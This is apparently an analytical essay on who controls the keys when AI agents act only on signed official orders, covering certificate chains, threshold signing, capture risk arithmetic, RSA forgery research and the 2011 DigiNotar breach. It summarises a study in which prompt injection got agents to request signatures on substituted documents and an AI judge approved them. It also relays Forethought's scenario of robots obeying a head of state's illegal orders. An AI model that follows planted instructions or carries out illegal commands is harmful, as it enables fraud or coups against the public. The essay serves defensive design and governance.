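# Who Controls the Keys When AI Obeys Signed Orders: Capture of the Root of Trust

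## Signed orders, keys and where trust begins

A digital signature is a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Governments and companies already use such signatures on contracts, tax filings and software. Engineers can also build an AI system that acts only on orders with a valid signature from an authorised office. Command over the AI then depends on who holds the keys, who vouches for them, and who runs the software that checks the signatures.

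Every such arrangement depends on a root of trust, which is the key, device or party that a system trusts without further proof and from which all other trust derives. The people who choose the root can lose control of it to others.

### One order from a ministry

Suppose a finance ministry runs an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions such as making payments. An official who wants the agent to pay two million euros into a flood relief fund writes the order as a file, m, and signs it. Signing uses a pair of keys, a private key sk that the official keeps secret and a public key pk that anyone may have. The official computes the signature σ = Sign(sk, m), and anyone can check it by computing Verify(pk, m, σ), which returns accept or reject. Changing one digit of the amount makes the check fail, and nobody without sk can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new order.

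A careful ministry keeps sk in a hardware security module (HSM) rather than on a laptop. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that holds a private key and signs without releasing it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) explains that the device generates the key internally and returns only the finished signature, so a thief who copies the computer's memory finds no key there.

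So far nothing ties pk to the ministry. Some designs derive an identifier from the key itself. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a scheme for agents that work across organisations, an agent's identifier is a fixed-length fingerprint of its public key, so no one can choose an identifier at will. But the fingerprint does not show which office the key belongs to, so this design also needs a certificate.

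A certificate is a signed statement of which public key belongs to whom, and the organisation that signs it is a certificate authority (CA). The ministry's certificate might carry the signature of a government CA, whose own certificate carries the signature of a national one. The verifier is the software or hardware that decides whether the AI may act on the order. It works up this chain, checking each signature with the key from the certificate above, until it reaches a trust anchor, a root public key that somebody stored in the verifier in advance. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for registering AI agents, cites the 2008 internet standard for this procedure. No certificate authenticates the anchor. The verifier accepts it because somebody chose to include it in the root store, the list of anchors the verifier trusts.

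The verifier next checks whether the key or certificate has been revoked, meaning declared invalid before it expires. The official may have resigned or lost the signing card, for example. The verifier uses the latest revocation data, which doesn't include any revocations made since its last update.

A genuine key can still sign an order that its holder had no authority to give, so the verifier also needs to know what each office may command. The closest published design to the ministry's case comes from Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, which places a checking program between an AI agent and the tools it uses. The principal, who can be an organisational role with an official certificate or seal, signs a mandate:

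M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ_P)

Here P is the principal and A is the agent. Σ lists the permitted tools with limits on their use, such as a cap on total payments, and Γ holds conditions such as the time of day. V is the period of validity, D specifies whether the agent may delegate its authority, and σ_P is the principal's signature over everything else. An agent that delegates can only narrow the grant. The sub-mandate's scope must satisfy Σ′ ⊆ Σ, and a step that needed human confirmation must still need it after any further delegation.

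The program decides whether to allow each attempted action without using a language model. It permits the action if a valid grant covers it and allows automatic execution, escalates to a human if the grant requires confirmation, and denies it otherwise. Reasons for denial include an expired chain, an unverifiable signature, an unknown tool, and revocation data older than a set limit.

Orders that move money or force also need protection against reuse, because someone who records last month's genuine payment order could submit it again. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for agents that write and publish software, guards against this with a fresh random challenge for every signature and a counter that must always rise. A counter that fails to rise suggests a cloned key and triggers revocation. If the ministry's order passes all these checks, the verifier releases the action and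 the agent pays the fund.

### What a valid signature proves

Passing every check shows that someone used the private key to sign this exact file, and that this particular verifier accepted the signature using the trust anchors, rules and revocation data it held at that moment.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in the November 2000 issue of Crypto-Gram that the mathematics of a digital signature shows only that the private key was in some computer when that computer calculated the signature. It is an assumption that Alice, the key's owner, put it there, and a much larger one that she meant to sign the document. The signature also doesn't show whether an official signed willingly or under threat.

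AI widens the gap because software that reads untrusted text may now request the signature. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) describes a case in which a staff member has logged in properly and holds the right permissions, but an attacker has hidden an instruction in the data the AI reads. The identity check passes and the permissions are legitimate, so the cryptographic service has no reason to refuse the request.

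Sambrook and Sovio measured this problem with keys in protected storage. In 144 trials on three models that were prone to following planted instructions, attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without further safeguards and never with the full set. They also separately tested one safeguard, an AI judge that compared each signing request with what the user had originally asked for. It approved a substitute document in all 60 trials in which that document had a plausible file name. Cruder safeguards worked, requiring either that the operator register a fingerprint of the exact document beforehand or that a human approve the request. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that the less an operator can commit to in advance, the weaker the guarantee. This is a problem for a ministry, which would want an agent for the tasks that nobody can specify in advance.

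A signature does not show whether an order is lawful or wise. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching a compact mathematical proof that an action meets stated conditions. This would help where someone can write the condition formally, as with a spending limit, but the test for whether a decree is constitutional can rarely be written that way.

The verifier deserves as much suspicion as the key, because an order's validity depends on which verifier checks it. Two machines with different trust anchors can disagree about whether the same file is valid, even when both work correctly. Someone who adds their own anchor to the ministry's verifier can therefore sign orders that it accepts as valid, without stealing a key.

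### Theft, capture and the four powers

A thief who takes one official's key can forge any order that official has the authority to give, until somebody notices and revokes the certificate. The damage may be terrible, but the people who run the system still control the remedy.

Capture means gaining lasting control of a root of trust, so that the captor decides which orders pass. The captor can replace any key that the ministry revokes, or prevent the revocation. One route is to break in, as an intruder did in 2011 at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. Other routes include a court order, a friendly appointment, the purchase of a company or physical possession of the building, and several of these are legal. A captor can also make every genuine order fail without ever forging one, which may be enough to stop a parliament or a court from using the state's own machines.

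Capture can run through four distinct powers.

| Power | What the holder does | Passing a forged order | Blocking a genuine order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Certifies which key belongs to which office | Certify one's own key as the ministry's | Decline to renew the ministry's certificate |
| Revoke | Declares keys and certificates invalid | Leave a stolen key in force | Revoke the ministry's certificate |
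| Verify | Runs the check and applies its result | Return "accept" regardless | Return "reject" regardless |
| Update | Changes the verifier's software, rules or trust anchors | Add an anchor of one's own | Remove the ministry's anchor |

Designers often put several of these powers in one place. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, a registry enrols developers, signs each agent's certificate with its root key, lets others look up and verify certificates, and revokes them. Revoking one agent's certificate also invalidates every agent to which it delegated authority. This is useful after a break-in, but someone who captured the registry could use it to disable a whole department's agents at once. The protocol allows a central registry, a federation of several, or a distributed ledger, so the deploying organisation chooses how concentrated these powers are.

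### Why obedience raises the stakes

States have always had forged seals and usurped offices, but a usurper still needed people to carry out orders, and they could stall, leak or refuse. Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a working population, and that this need spreads power through a society. AI that can replace those people and that obeys one person would remove that need. Forethought regards human reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders as a crucial historical check, and expects a head of state or senior officer to find a coup much easier without it.

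In one of its scenarios, a state under threat buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, and the makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without a clear rule for when the two conflict. The robots then obey some illegal orders. A signature check would not have prevented this, because the head of state is the authorised signer and every order is genuine.

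The argument assumes AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, deployed deep inside armies and ministries. Forethought also grants that loyalty to a leader would not arise by default, because military and government systems would face scrutiny and pressure to follow the law. But the argument does not depend on full automation, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

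How much a captured root adds to this danger depends on what "acts only on signed orders" means. A signature may be necessary but not sufficient, so that the AI does nothing without one but may still decline a signed order that breaks the law. Or it may be both necessary and sufficient, so that the AI carries out any signed order within scope. Racioppi's program enforces only necessity, since it blocks actions or lets them pass and never compels the agent to attempt one. Under either reading, whoever captures the root can make the AI refuse. They can also control what it does if a signature is sufficient, or if the model's makers have trained it to comply with anything that passes the check.

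There will be pressure to treat a valid signature as enough for a machine to obey an order. To lower the risk of coups, Forethought would want autonomous military systems to refuse some orders even when a leader insists that they are legal, but it doubts that people will trust machines with such judgments. Officers who want predictable machines will ask for ones that obey any valid order. The safeguards that human subordinates used to provide must then come from how the keys are arranged.

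### Signed authorization for AI in 2026

Governments are quickly giving work to AI agents. *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (Webindia123, 2026) reports a national project in the United Arab Emirates to convert half of government operations, services and tasks to agentic AI within two years. In the United States, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command, according to *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) found no public evidence by November that the Pentagon had updated the directive.

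The existing directive requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli objects that the directive does not provide a mechanism for meeting this requirement. Oktenli proposes a check outside the AI model, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI does not control. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a fixed period for authorization and abort if none arrived. The article does not report any fielded system that works this way.

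Blycha and colleagues propose a more detailed mechanism, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It would enter every AI agent in a registry, tie it to a legally responsible person or body, and check its actions against signed legal instruments. The registry is the "independent root of trust", though who should govern it remains partly unsettled. Their military example is a search and rescue drone in a fictional exercise. An officer's approval cryptographically executes the mission plan, and a chip in the drone blocks manoeuvres outside the plan even when the radio link drops. AULA is being simulated on a supercomputer, and quantitative results are still to come.

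Estonia has the most concrete state programme. In June, the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announced a decision to develop "AI ID codes" that give an agent limited and auditable powers. A companion project, described in the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, runs from May 2026 to April 2028 with a one-million-euro budget and will test how a public service can verify an agent's authority. These projects mostly reverse the direction of authority in the ministry example, because a citizen or company authorises the agent and the state checks that authorisation before dealing with it.

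Agent signing has advanced furthest in commerce and software, where it mostly identifies programs to one another. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, describes standards that issue certificates to running software and others that control an agent's access to tools. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) presents a public pilot of an agent registry whose root service is governed by a committee. Even in these fields, practice lags behind design. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, which found that 53% relied on fixed passwords or access tokens that anyone could copy and use. Neither Ganesan's scheme nor Racioppi's was a finished system when its author described it, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure* leaves out key management, where capture would happen.

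No published source describes a working state system whose AI acts only on signed official orders, though a classified one could exist. Evidence about how roots of trust change hands therefore has to come from older systems, such as web certificates, software updates, official seals and the accounts of disputed governments. The technical evidence carries over well because the proposed AI schemes reuse the same certificates and chains. The evidence is less useful for predicting how a model will treat an order that has passed every check, because a web browser that accepts a bad certificate does not then command anyone.

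## Listing everyone who can make the AI obey or refuse

Anyone who designs or judges such an arrangement should first write down every party who could make a forged order pass or a genuine one fail. The list should name specific parties, such as an agency, a company, or the minister who makes the appointments. For the finance ministry's payment agent, the list would cover at least these roles.

| Party | How a forged order could pass | How a genuine order could fail |
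|---|---|---|
| Root key holders | Enough of them certify a false key | Enough of them withhold their signatures |
| Whoever appoints the holders | Fills enough seats with allies | Fills enough seats with allies |
| Certificate authority | Certifies a false key | Declines to renew the ministry's certificate |
| Revocation service | Leaves a stolen key in force | Revokes the ministry's certificate |
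| Verifier's author | Hides a flaw that lets bad orders through | Hides a fault that rejects good ones |
| Update signer | Signs software that accepts a false key | Signs software that rejects the real key |
| Host | Alters the running software, if the hardware allows it | Cuts the power or the connection |
| Model's supplier | No route while the verifier sits outside the model | Withdraws the model or changes its behaviour |
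| Anyone who breaks the signature algorithm | Computes a valid signature without the key | Forges a revocation notice |

The model's supplier is easy to overlook because it holds no keys, but it can prevent the AI from carrying out an order that passes every check. Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that a supplier with no command authority can still limit what a state does with its AI by building refusals into the model, releasing a version that behaves differently, or suspending the service. Their argument is conceptual and concerns armed forces, but it applies to any agent whose model an outside company controls.

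### Finding the smallest groups

Some parties on the list can act alone and others need partners. A minimal capturing group is a set of parties whose control is enough to make the AI accept a forged order or refuse a genuine one, and in which every member is needed. One system can have many such groups of different sizes.

An analyst can find everyone able to make the AI obey or refuse by starting with a bad outcome, such as "the AI accepts a forged payment order", and listing the events that could cause it. The analyst joins events with "or" if any one would be enough and with "and" if several must happen together, then breaks each event down the same way until every remaining event is the capture of a named party. The next step is to write out each combination that leads to the outcome and delete any that contains a smaller one. For example, if the software vendor can cause the outcome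 alone, "vendor and host" is deleted. The analyst then repeats the exercise for "the AI refuses a genuine order", because the groups will differ. Reliability engineers use the same method to find which combinations of failed parts would stop a plant, and call the results minimal cut sets.

Suppose that a root key signs the ministry's certificate directly, that any three of its five holders can use it, and that the certificate lasts only a few months. One vendor writes the verifier and signs its updates, one agency runs revocation, and one company hosts the system. Suppose too that the hardware runs only verifier software that the vendor has signed, so the host can switch the system off but cannot alter it. Write V, A and W for the capture of the vendor, the agency and the hosting company, and H for the capture of at least three holders. Then:

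forged order passes = V or H

genuine order fails = V or A or W or H

Eleven minimal groups can forge orders: the vendor alone and each of the ten possible trios of holders. Thirteen can block orders, because the agency and the host can each do so alone, in addition to those eleven. The agency could also help a thief by leaving a stolen ministry key in force, but only until the certificate expires and the holders decline to renew it. The example leaves out this case because it counts only lasting control.

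Now give each party a 5% chance of capture in a year, independently of the others. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such a rate. The chance that three or more of the five holders fall is:

P(H) = 10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The chance that a forged order can pass is far higher, because the vendor alone is enough:

P(V or H) = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.0012) ≈ 5.1%

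Almost all of this risk comes from the vendor. If the ministry spent its security budget on more key holders and moved from 3 of 5 to 4 of 7, the total would fall only from 5.11% to 5.02%. Splitting the update key helps much more. If an update needs signatures from any three of five people, none of whom holds a share of the root key, the chance of a forgery drops to 1 − (1 − 0.00116)², or about 0.23%. The number of minimal groups that can commit a forgery rises from eleven to twenty, but each now needs three people.

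The same change reduces the risk of blocking much less. The chance that somebody can stop genuine orders falls from 14.4% to 10.0%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the agency and the host, each of which can still block orders alone. A designer who listed the vendor only as a possible forger would estimate the chance of blocking at 9.9% both before and after the split, and would miss part of the split's benefit. Adding the model's supplier as another party able to block orders would bring the chance back up to 14.5%.

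These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the hardware stops the host from altering the verifier. If the host can alter it, the chance of a forgery is 9.9% with a single update key and 5.2% with a split one, and the host would replace the vendor as the weakest point.

### The trade-off inside a threshold

Raising the number of signatures required makes orders harder to forge and easier to block. With a k-of-n threshold, a forger must control at least k of the n keyholders. Someone who wants to block all orders must control at least n − k + 1, which leaves at most k − 1 free to sign.

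Forging therefore takes k holders and blocking takes n − k + 1. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of holders, raising k makes forging harder and blocking easier. The figures below are for five holders, with the same 5% chance for each.

| Signatures required | Holders needed to forge | Holders needed to block | Chance of forging | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
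| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Making forging and blocking each require one more person takes two more holders. With a 4-of-7 threshold, each attack needs four people, and the chance of each falls to about 0.02%. The real risk of blocking is higher than the figure in the table, because holders also die, fall ill and lose their devices. Orders are blocked whenever n − k + 1 people fail to turn up, whereas forging needs k people to take part. This is one reason for the careful ceremonies around root keys.

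The right balance depends on which failure would do more harm. A system that can fire weapons should probably lean towards a 4-of-5 threshold, since a false order could kill people before anyone noticed. A system that pays pensions may need a lower one. AULA, the legal registration scheme for AI agents, leaves this choice to whoever drafts the instrument that governs an agent. Its "conjunction clause" lists actions that no single party may execute, such as payments above a set amount. As Blycha and colleagues describe it, separately administered checkpoints each hold a share of the necessary credential and release it only after independently approving the action. The clause sets how many shares are needed, from two up to one from every party it names. In their defence example, a commander and a legal officer must both approve certain attacks. This is a 2-of-2 threshold, so a forger would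 need both of them, and either one can block an attack.

The yearly figures also assume that any captured holder is found and replaced before the next year begins. If captures go unnoticed, they accumulate. Over ten years, a holder with a 5% yearly risk has a 40% chance of being captured, and the chance that at least three of the five have been captured is about 32%, compared with 1.2% if captured holders are replaced every year. Most of the protection in a 3-of-5 threshold therefore depends on regular checks that the holders still control their keys and still answer to nobody else.

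### When one person appoints all the holders

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the captures are independent. If one person can appoint all five root key holders and replace them at will, that person is a minimal capturing group of one, both for forging and for blocking. If the appointer also has a 5% chance of being captured, the chance that the root key is captured rises from 0.12% to 5.1%, even though the system still collects signatures from three different people.

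Splitting the update key no longer helps much either. If the same person appoints its five holders too, the chance of a forgery is 5.2%, compared with 0.23% when the holders are independent. Having a second person appoint the update key's holders nearly doubles the chance to 10.0%, because either appointer could then forge an order alone. Separate appointers help when they divide the seats for one key so that none of them can fill k seats.

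Fixed terms slow an appointer down. If the five holders serve five-year terms and one seat falls vacant each year, a new appointer cannot fill a majority until the third vacancy. This works only if the appointer cannot dismiss holders early or enlarge the board.

A single event can also capture several holders who have no common boss, for instance because they bought the same device, store their shares in the same building or answer to the same court. A 1% yearly chance of an event that captures all five at once raises the root key's risk to about 1.1%, nearly ten times what it would be if holders were only captured independently. A designer should therefore ask, for each pair of parties on the list, what single event could capture both. Any party that could cause such an event, such as the device's manufacturer or the court, also belongs on the list.

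AULA's registry runs alongside a separate system, the control plane, which holds the instruments that define each agent's authority, records its current legal status and sends revocations to the checkpoints. Blycha and colleagues require the registry to be independent of every company that operates or deploys AI. They have not settled whether the registrar must also be independent of whoever runs the control planes, or whether separating the two roles and their keys is enough.

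When two organisations sign a contract under AULA, the registry holds a seal that fixes the authoritative version, and the system compares the version each side applied against that seal. A control-plane operator who sent out an altered contract would leave a visible mismatch and would need the registrar's help to hide it, so the minimal group has two members. If a single agency does both jobs with separate staff and separate keys, a corrupt employee still needs a partner, but the head of the agency, who appoints both teams, does not. Separating the roles within an agency therefore protects against theft by insiders, but only a registrar appointed by someone else would help against capture by the agency's head.

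The comparison also covers only part of what agents do. Blycha and colleagues say that AULA's threat model, the formal statement of which attacks it must withstand, still has to address actions governed only by an organisation's internal instruments, which no outside party can check. It must also address checkpoints that forge or suppress their own records, organisations that collude to report matching results, and a control-plane operator who is malicious or unavailable. A ministry's orders to its own agent would mostly fall under internal instruments, so this gap matters more to a state than what AULA already covers.

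### Breaking the signature algorithm

These sums hold only if nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. A captor who could do that would not need any of the key holders, whatever the threshold, because the verifier checks only whether the final signature is valid.

In September 2026, researchers forged signatures for an old version of RSA, one of the most widely used signature schemes, without recovering the private key. An RSA public key contains a very large number, and the private key comes from that number's two prime factors. Cryptographers had assumed that a forger would have to find the factors first. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* reports that the attack on a 1024-bit key took 1,380 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), compared with an estimated 500,000 to 1 million for factoring.

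Google DeepMind reduced the computation needed for the attack in November. Two of its AI agents, working with cryptographers, repeated it in under four days using 391 core-years, according to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. The reduction came mostly from better code and better organisation of the work. The team ran the attack against software that imitated a signing device, and reported no attack on a working system.

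Whoever configures the signing device belongs on the list, because its settings can determine whether the attack is practical. The attacker must be able to send the device data they choose, and needs about four billion signatures from it before settling on the order to forge. The forged order would pass even if the ministry's HSM worked exactly as designed. A device that answered a thousand requests a second would supply four billion signatures in about 46 days, while one limited to a thousand a day would take nearly 11,000 years. The attack also does not apply if the device itself computes the fingerprint of the message it signs, instead of accepting one from the caller.

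DeepMind's second result concerns factoring in bulk. Antipov reports that after preparatory computation about equal to the work of breaking one 1024-bit key, each further key could take about one-thirtieth of that work. On those figures, breaking a hundred keys would take little more work than breaking four does now. Nobody has implemented the method. It would suit an attacker who wanted to take over a whole state's old keys rather than one ministry's.

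Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. However, the September team lowered its estimate of their strength for blind signatures, in which the signer cannot see what it is signing. The US standards body NIST no longer allows new signatures with 1024-bit keys, but it still allows systems to verify old ones. A verifier might therefore accept a forged 1024-bit signature even if the ministry signs with something stronger. The list should cover every algorithm and key length that the verifier accepts, because an attacker will choose the weakest.

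On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, are unaffected. They have restricted access to the findings and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

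The statement names no algorithm and does not specify whether the weaknesses would let anyone forge a signature. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Most digital signatures in use today rely on one or the other. A cautious designer should therefore add a row for those who know about the weaknesses, currently the two companies, the US government and anyone they have briefed. Nobody has shown that any of them can forge an order, but a foreign defence ministry would still want to know that the row exists.

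Even a small chance that somebody breaks the algorithm matters in a well-built system. When both keys were split among independent holders, the example gave a 0.23% yearly risk of forgery. A 1% chance of a break raises that risk to 1.2%, and adding more holders would barely lower it.

Replacing the algorithm doesn't remove the risk, because new schemes can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers withdrew it after confirming the finding. No production system was affected. One precaution is to require two signatures on every order, from schemes based on unrelated mathematics. A forger must then break both schemes, but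 genuine orders stop if either is withdrawn, which is the same trade-off as with a 2-of-2 threshold.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the episode has made the ability to change algorithms the measure of readiness, rather than faith in any one algorithm. For an AI that obeys signed orders, whoever signs the verifier's updates has that ability. An emergency change would also replace the trust anchors, under time pressure and while officials expected unfamiliar keys, so anyone who had captured the update process could add a key of their own.

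## Controlling who can issue credentials

A captor who can issue certificates can certify their own key as the finance ministry's, without breaking an algorithm or stealing a key. In 2011 an intruder gained the ability to issue certificates from the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's final report for the Dutch interior ministry, reconstructed the breach.

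### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. By 2011 it sold website certificates that browsers worldwide accepted, and certificates for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. It also issued certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate programme. Citizen login, vehicle registration and land registration relied on that programme.

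DigiNotar's staff could reach the CA servers only through interlocking doors, a hand scanner and a PIN. The company had also divided its network into 24 segments, with the CA servers in a protected one, but the firewall between the segments had many exceptions. The intruder entered through public web servers on 17 June 2011, moved into the office network, and reached the CA segment on 1 July. The intruder's first attempts to issue certificates, a day later, failed. On 10 July the intruder succeeded with a certificate for Google's websites, and had issued 283 false certificates by the end of that day.

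DigiNotar had an automated daily test that could have caught the false certificates almost at once by comparing the certificates its servers had issued with its back-office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it revealed a mismatch. They revoked the false certificates they could find, but the intruder issued another 124 the next day. An outside firm then reported that the intruder had compromised one web server and one CA server. Fox-IT later found that the intruder had compromised all eight CA servers, and counted at least 531 false certificates.

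By the end of July DigiNotar believed it had contained the incident. It had missed a certificate valid for any web address ending in google.com, and from 4 August an attacker used it on a large scale to impersonate Google. Browsers often check with a CA whether a certificate is still valid, so DigiNotar's server recorded the victims' IP addresses. The requests came from 298,140 addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the others that Fox-IT sampled belonged to relay services that hide a user's location. The number of people affected is uncertain, because several can share one address and some older browsers did not make this check.

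DigiNotar's server replied 654,313 times that the certificate was good, because it had no record of the serial number and the standard reply for an unknown number was "good". DigiNotar reversed this rule on 1 September on Fox-IT's advice, and the server then reported any serial number missing from the back-office records as revoked.

The public learned of the attack on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that the Chrome browser had displayed. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder created it and 41 days after the company first discovered false certificates.

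### Why the logs and hardware gave so little protection

Fox-IT could not establish which certificates were genuine, because the CA software kept its logs on servers where the intruder had full administrative rights. On the server for government certificates, the log stopped for eight hours on 2 July, presumably because the intruder had switched it off. The intruder had also deleted or altered database records. Suspicious entries were therefore only weak evidence of what had happened. Nor could a clean log rule out misuse, since, as Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out, the intruder might have backed up the records, issued certificates, and then restored the backup to remove every trace.

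The surviving logs recorded the name on each certificate but not the serial number, which DigiNotar needed to revoke it. For 198 of the 531 false certificates, Fox-IT found a log entry but no certificate. It also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate, including two on the government server, though some of these may have come from software errors. The count of 531 covers only certificates with conspicuous names, such as those of Google, the CIA and Mossad, so a false certificate in the name of an ordinary Dutch office would probably have gone unnoticed.

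Certificates issued before the break-in were suspect too, because the software may have been able to copy an old certificate's serial number and dates while substituting a new public key. DigiNotar therefore could not safely revoke only the certificates issued since June and leave the older ones valid. Under the same uncertainty, a state whose AI agents obey signed orders would have to reject every official's certificate from that CA until replacements arrived. An intruder who wanted only to stop the agents could do so by corrupting the CA's records, without submitting a forged order.

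DigiNotar kept its private keys in HSMs, but the intruder could use them without copying them. An employee activated each key by inserting a smartcard and entering a PIN, and the HSM then signed whatever the CA software sent it. The intruder controlled that software. Several of DigiNotar's CAs needed their keys active all the time because the software signed updated revocation lists automatically. DigiNotar could not produce records of when staff inserted or removed the cards.

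Fox-IT could clear only the group of CAs that served card payments in shops. The intruder had compromised their server as well, but DigiNotar reported that the smartcard needed to activate their keys had stayed in a vault throughout, so the HSM could not have used them. Keeping the card in a vault protected these CAs better than the HSM did, so a ministry that buys an HSM should ask how long each key stays active, which computer can request signatures, and who keeps the activation cards.

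### A state that depended on a broken authority

When Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, the Dutch government at first asked it to exempt the government's own certificates, according to Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011). The government's computer emergency team believed that DigiNotar issued these certificates separately and that the intruder had not reached them. Mozilla granted the exemption. The Register (2011) reported that Google, and possibly Microsoft, had made the same exception.

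The government's assessment relied largely on what DigiNotar had told it, and it lasted only a few days. On the afternoon of Friday 2 September, Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out false government certificates. According to Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie's *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, the Dutch justice inspectorate's review of the crisis, ministers met that evening. Officials then telephoned the board of DigiNotar's American owner, which agreed to let the state run the company's operations. The interior minister announced overnight that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar's certificates, and the state had taken over by ten on Saturday morning.

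The Dutch government took operational control of DigiNotar to keep its systems running while public bodies and companies moved to other providers. Officials also feared that browser makers would otherwise reject every certificate under the Dutch state's root, including those from providers that nobody had attacked. The owner consented and the emergency was real, but the government gained control about twenty hours after a briefing. A private certificate authority may therefore not stay independent of the state where it operates.

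The next dispute was over when to block DigiNotar's CAs. Microsoft had already removed DigiNotar's two root certificates from its trust list and was preparing an update to block every CA that the company owned or managed. The Dutch crisis committee feared that this would interrupt payments and other automated traffic. In *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*, Forstrom (2011) announced that Microsoft would delay the update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's explicit request, while releasing it elsewhere. Dutch users could still install it by hand.

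There was a reasonable case for the delay, because a sudden block could also have harmed people who relied on public services. The known attack was aimed almost entirely at Iran, so the extra week probably did little damage in the Netherlands. But officials could not have been sure of that when they asked for the delay, because the logs were unreliable. They were also judging the safety of certificates that their own services needed. Hoogstraaten and colleagues record that investigators could not copy two machines for examination because the tax authority needed them running. DigiNotar revoked its remaining government certificates on 28 September, more than three weeks after the government publicly withdrew its trust. Some certificates for the tax authority stayed in use after November.

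A ministry with AI agents should expect the same pressure to postpone removing a captured CA if no other provider can certify its officials. It can reduce this pressure by keeping a second CA ready and practising the switch. The second CA could also forge orders, so the ministry should keep it disabled in the verifier until a separate group of officials agrees to activate it.

Mozilla made its removal of DigiNotar permanent partly because the company had known of false certificates, including some for Mozilla's own add-ons website, for six weeks without telling Mozilla. Another CA, Comodo, had also issued false certificates earlier that year, but it reported them immediately and stayed in Firefox. This difference in treatment gives CAs a reason to report a breach, but only if they expect someone to discover what they conceal. A user's complaint exposed DigiNotar's false certificates. The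 court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

Supervision before the breach had been weak. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, an official review, found no clear criteria for it. ACM's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* records that the telecoms regulator demanded DigiNotar's latest audit report only on 31 August, and then relied on Fox-IT's findings to decide whether the company had broken the rules. The Dutch Safety Board, an independent investigator of accidents and disasters, examined how public bodies managed the safety of their digital communication with citizens in *Investigation Diginotar*. According to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, the Board concluded in June 2012 that senior administrators were directly responsible for that safety but were too distant from its problems to give direction.

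Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op het onderzoeksrapport van de Onderzoeksraad voor de Veiligheid* (2012) gives the interior minister's reply to the Dutch Safety Board, which wanted supervisors to enforce actual compliance with the rules and CAs to report incidents more readily. The minister promised visits to each CA at least once a year. The agency that runs PKIoverheid would also commission the annual break-in tests itself, instead of leaving this to the companies being tested. The second change is more useful for an AI system, because a captured CA would have a strong reason to choose a lenient tester.

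### Four controls on issuance

The root key should stay on a machine with no network connection. Staff use it a few times a year to certify intermediate CAs, which do the daily signing. If someone captures an intermediate CA, the root key holders revoke it and certify another, and every verifier keeps the same trust anchor. DigiNotar's root server was on the same network as its other CAs and signed revocation lists automatically, so the root key was available to the intruder too. Keeping the root key offline would have protected it for use in rebuilding the system, though it would not have prevented the 531 known certificates, which came from six other CAs.

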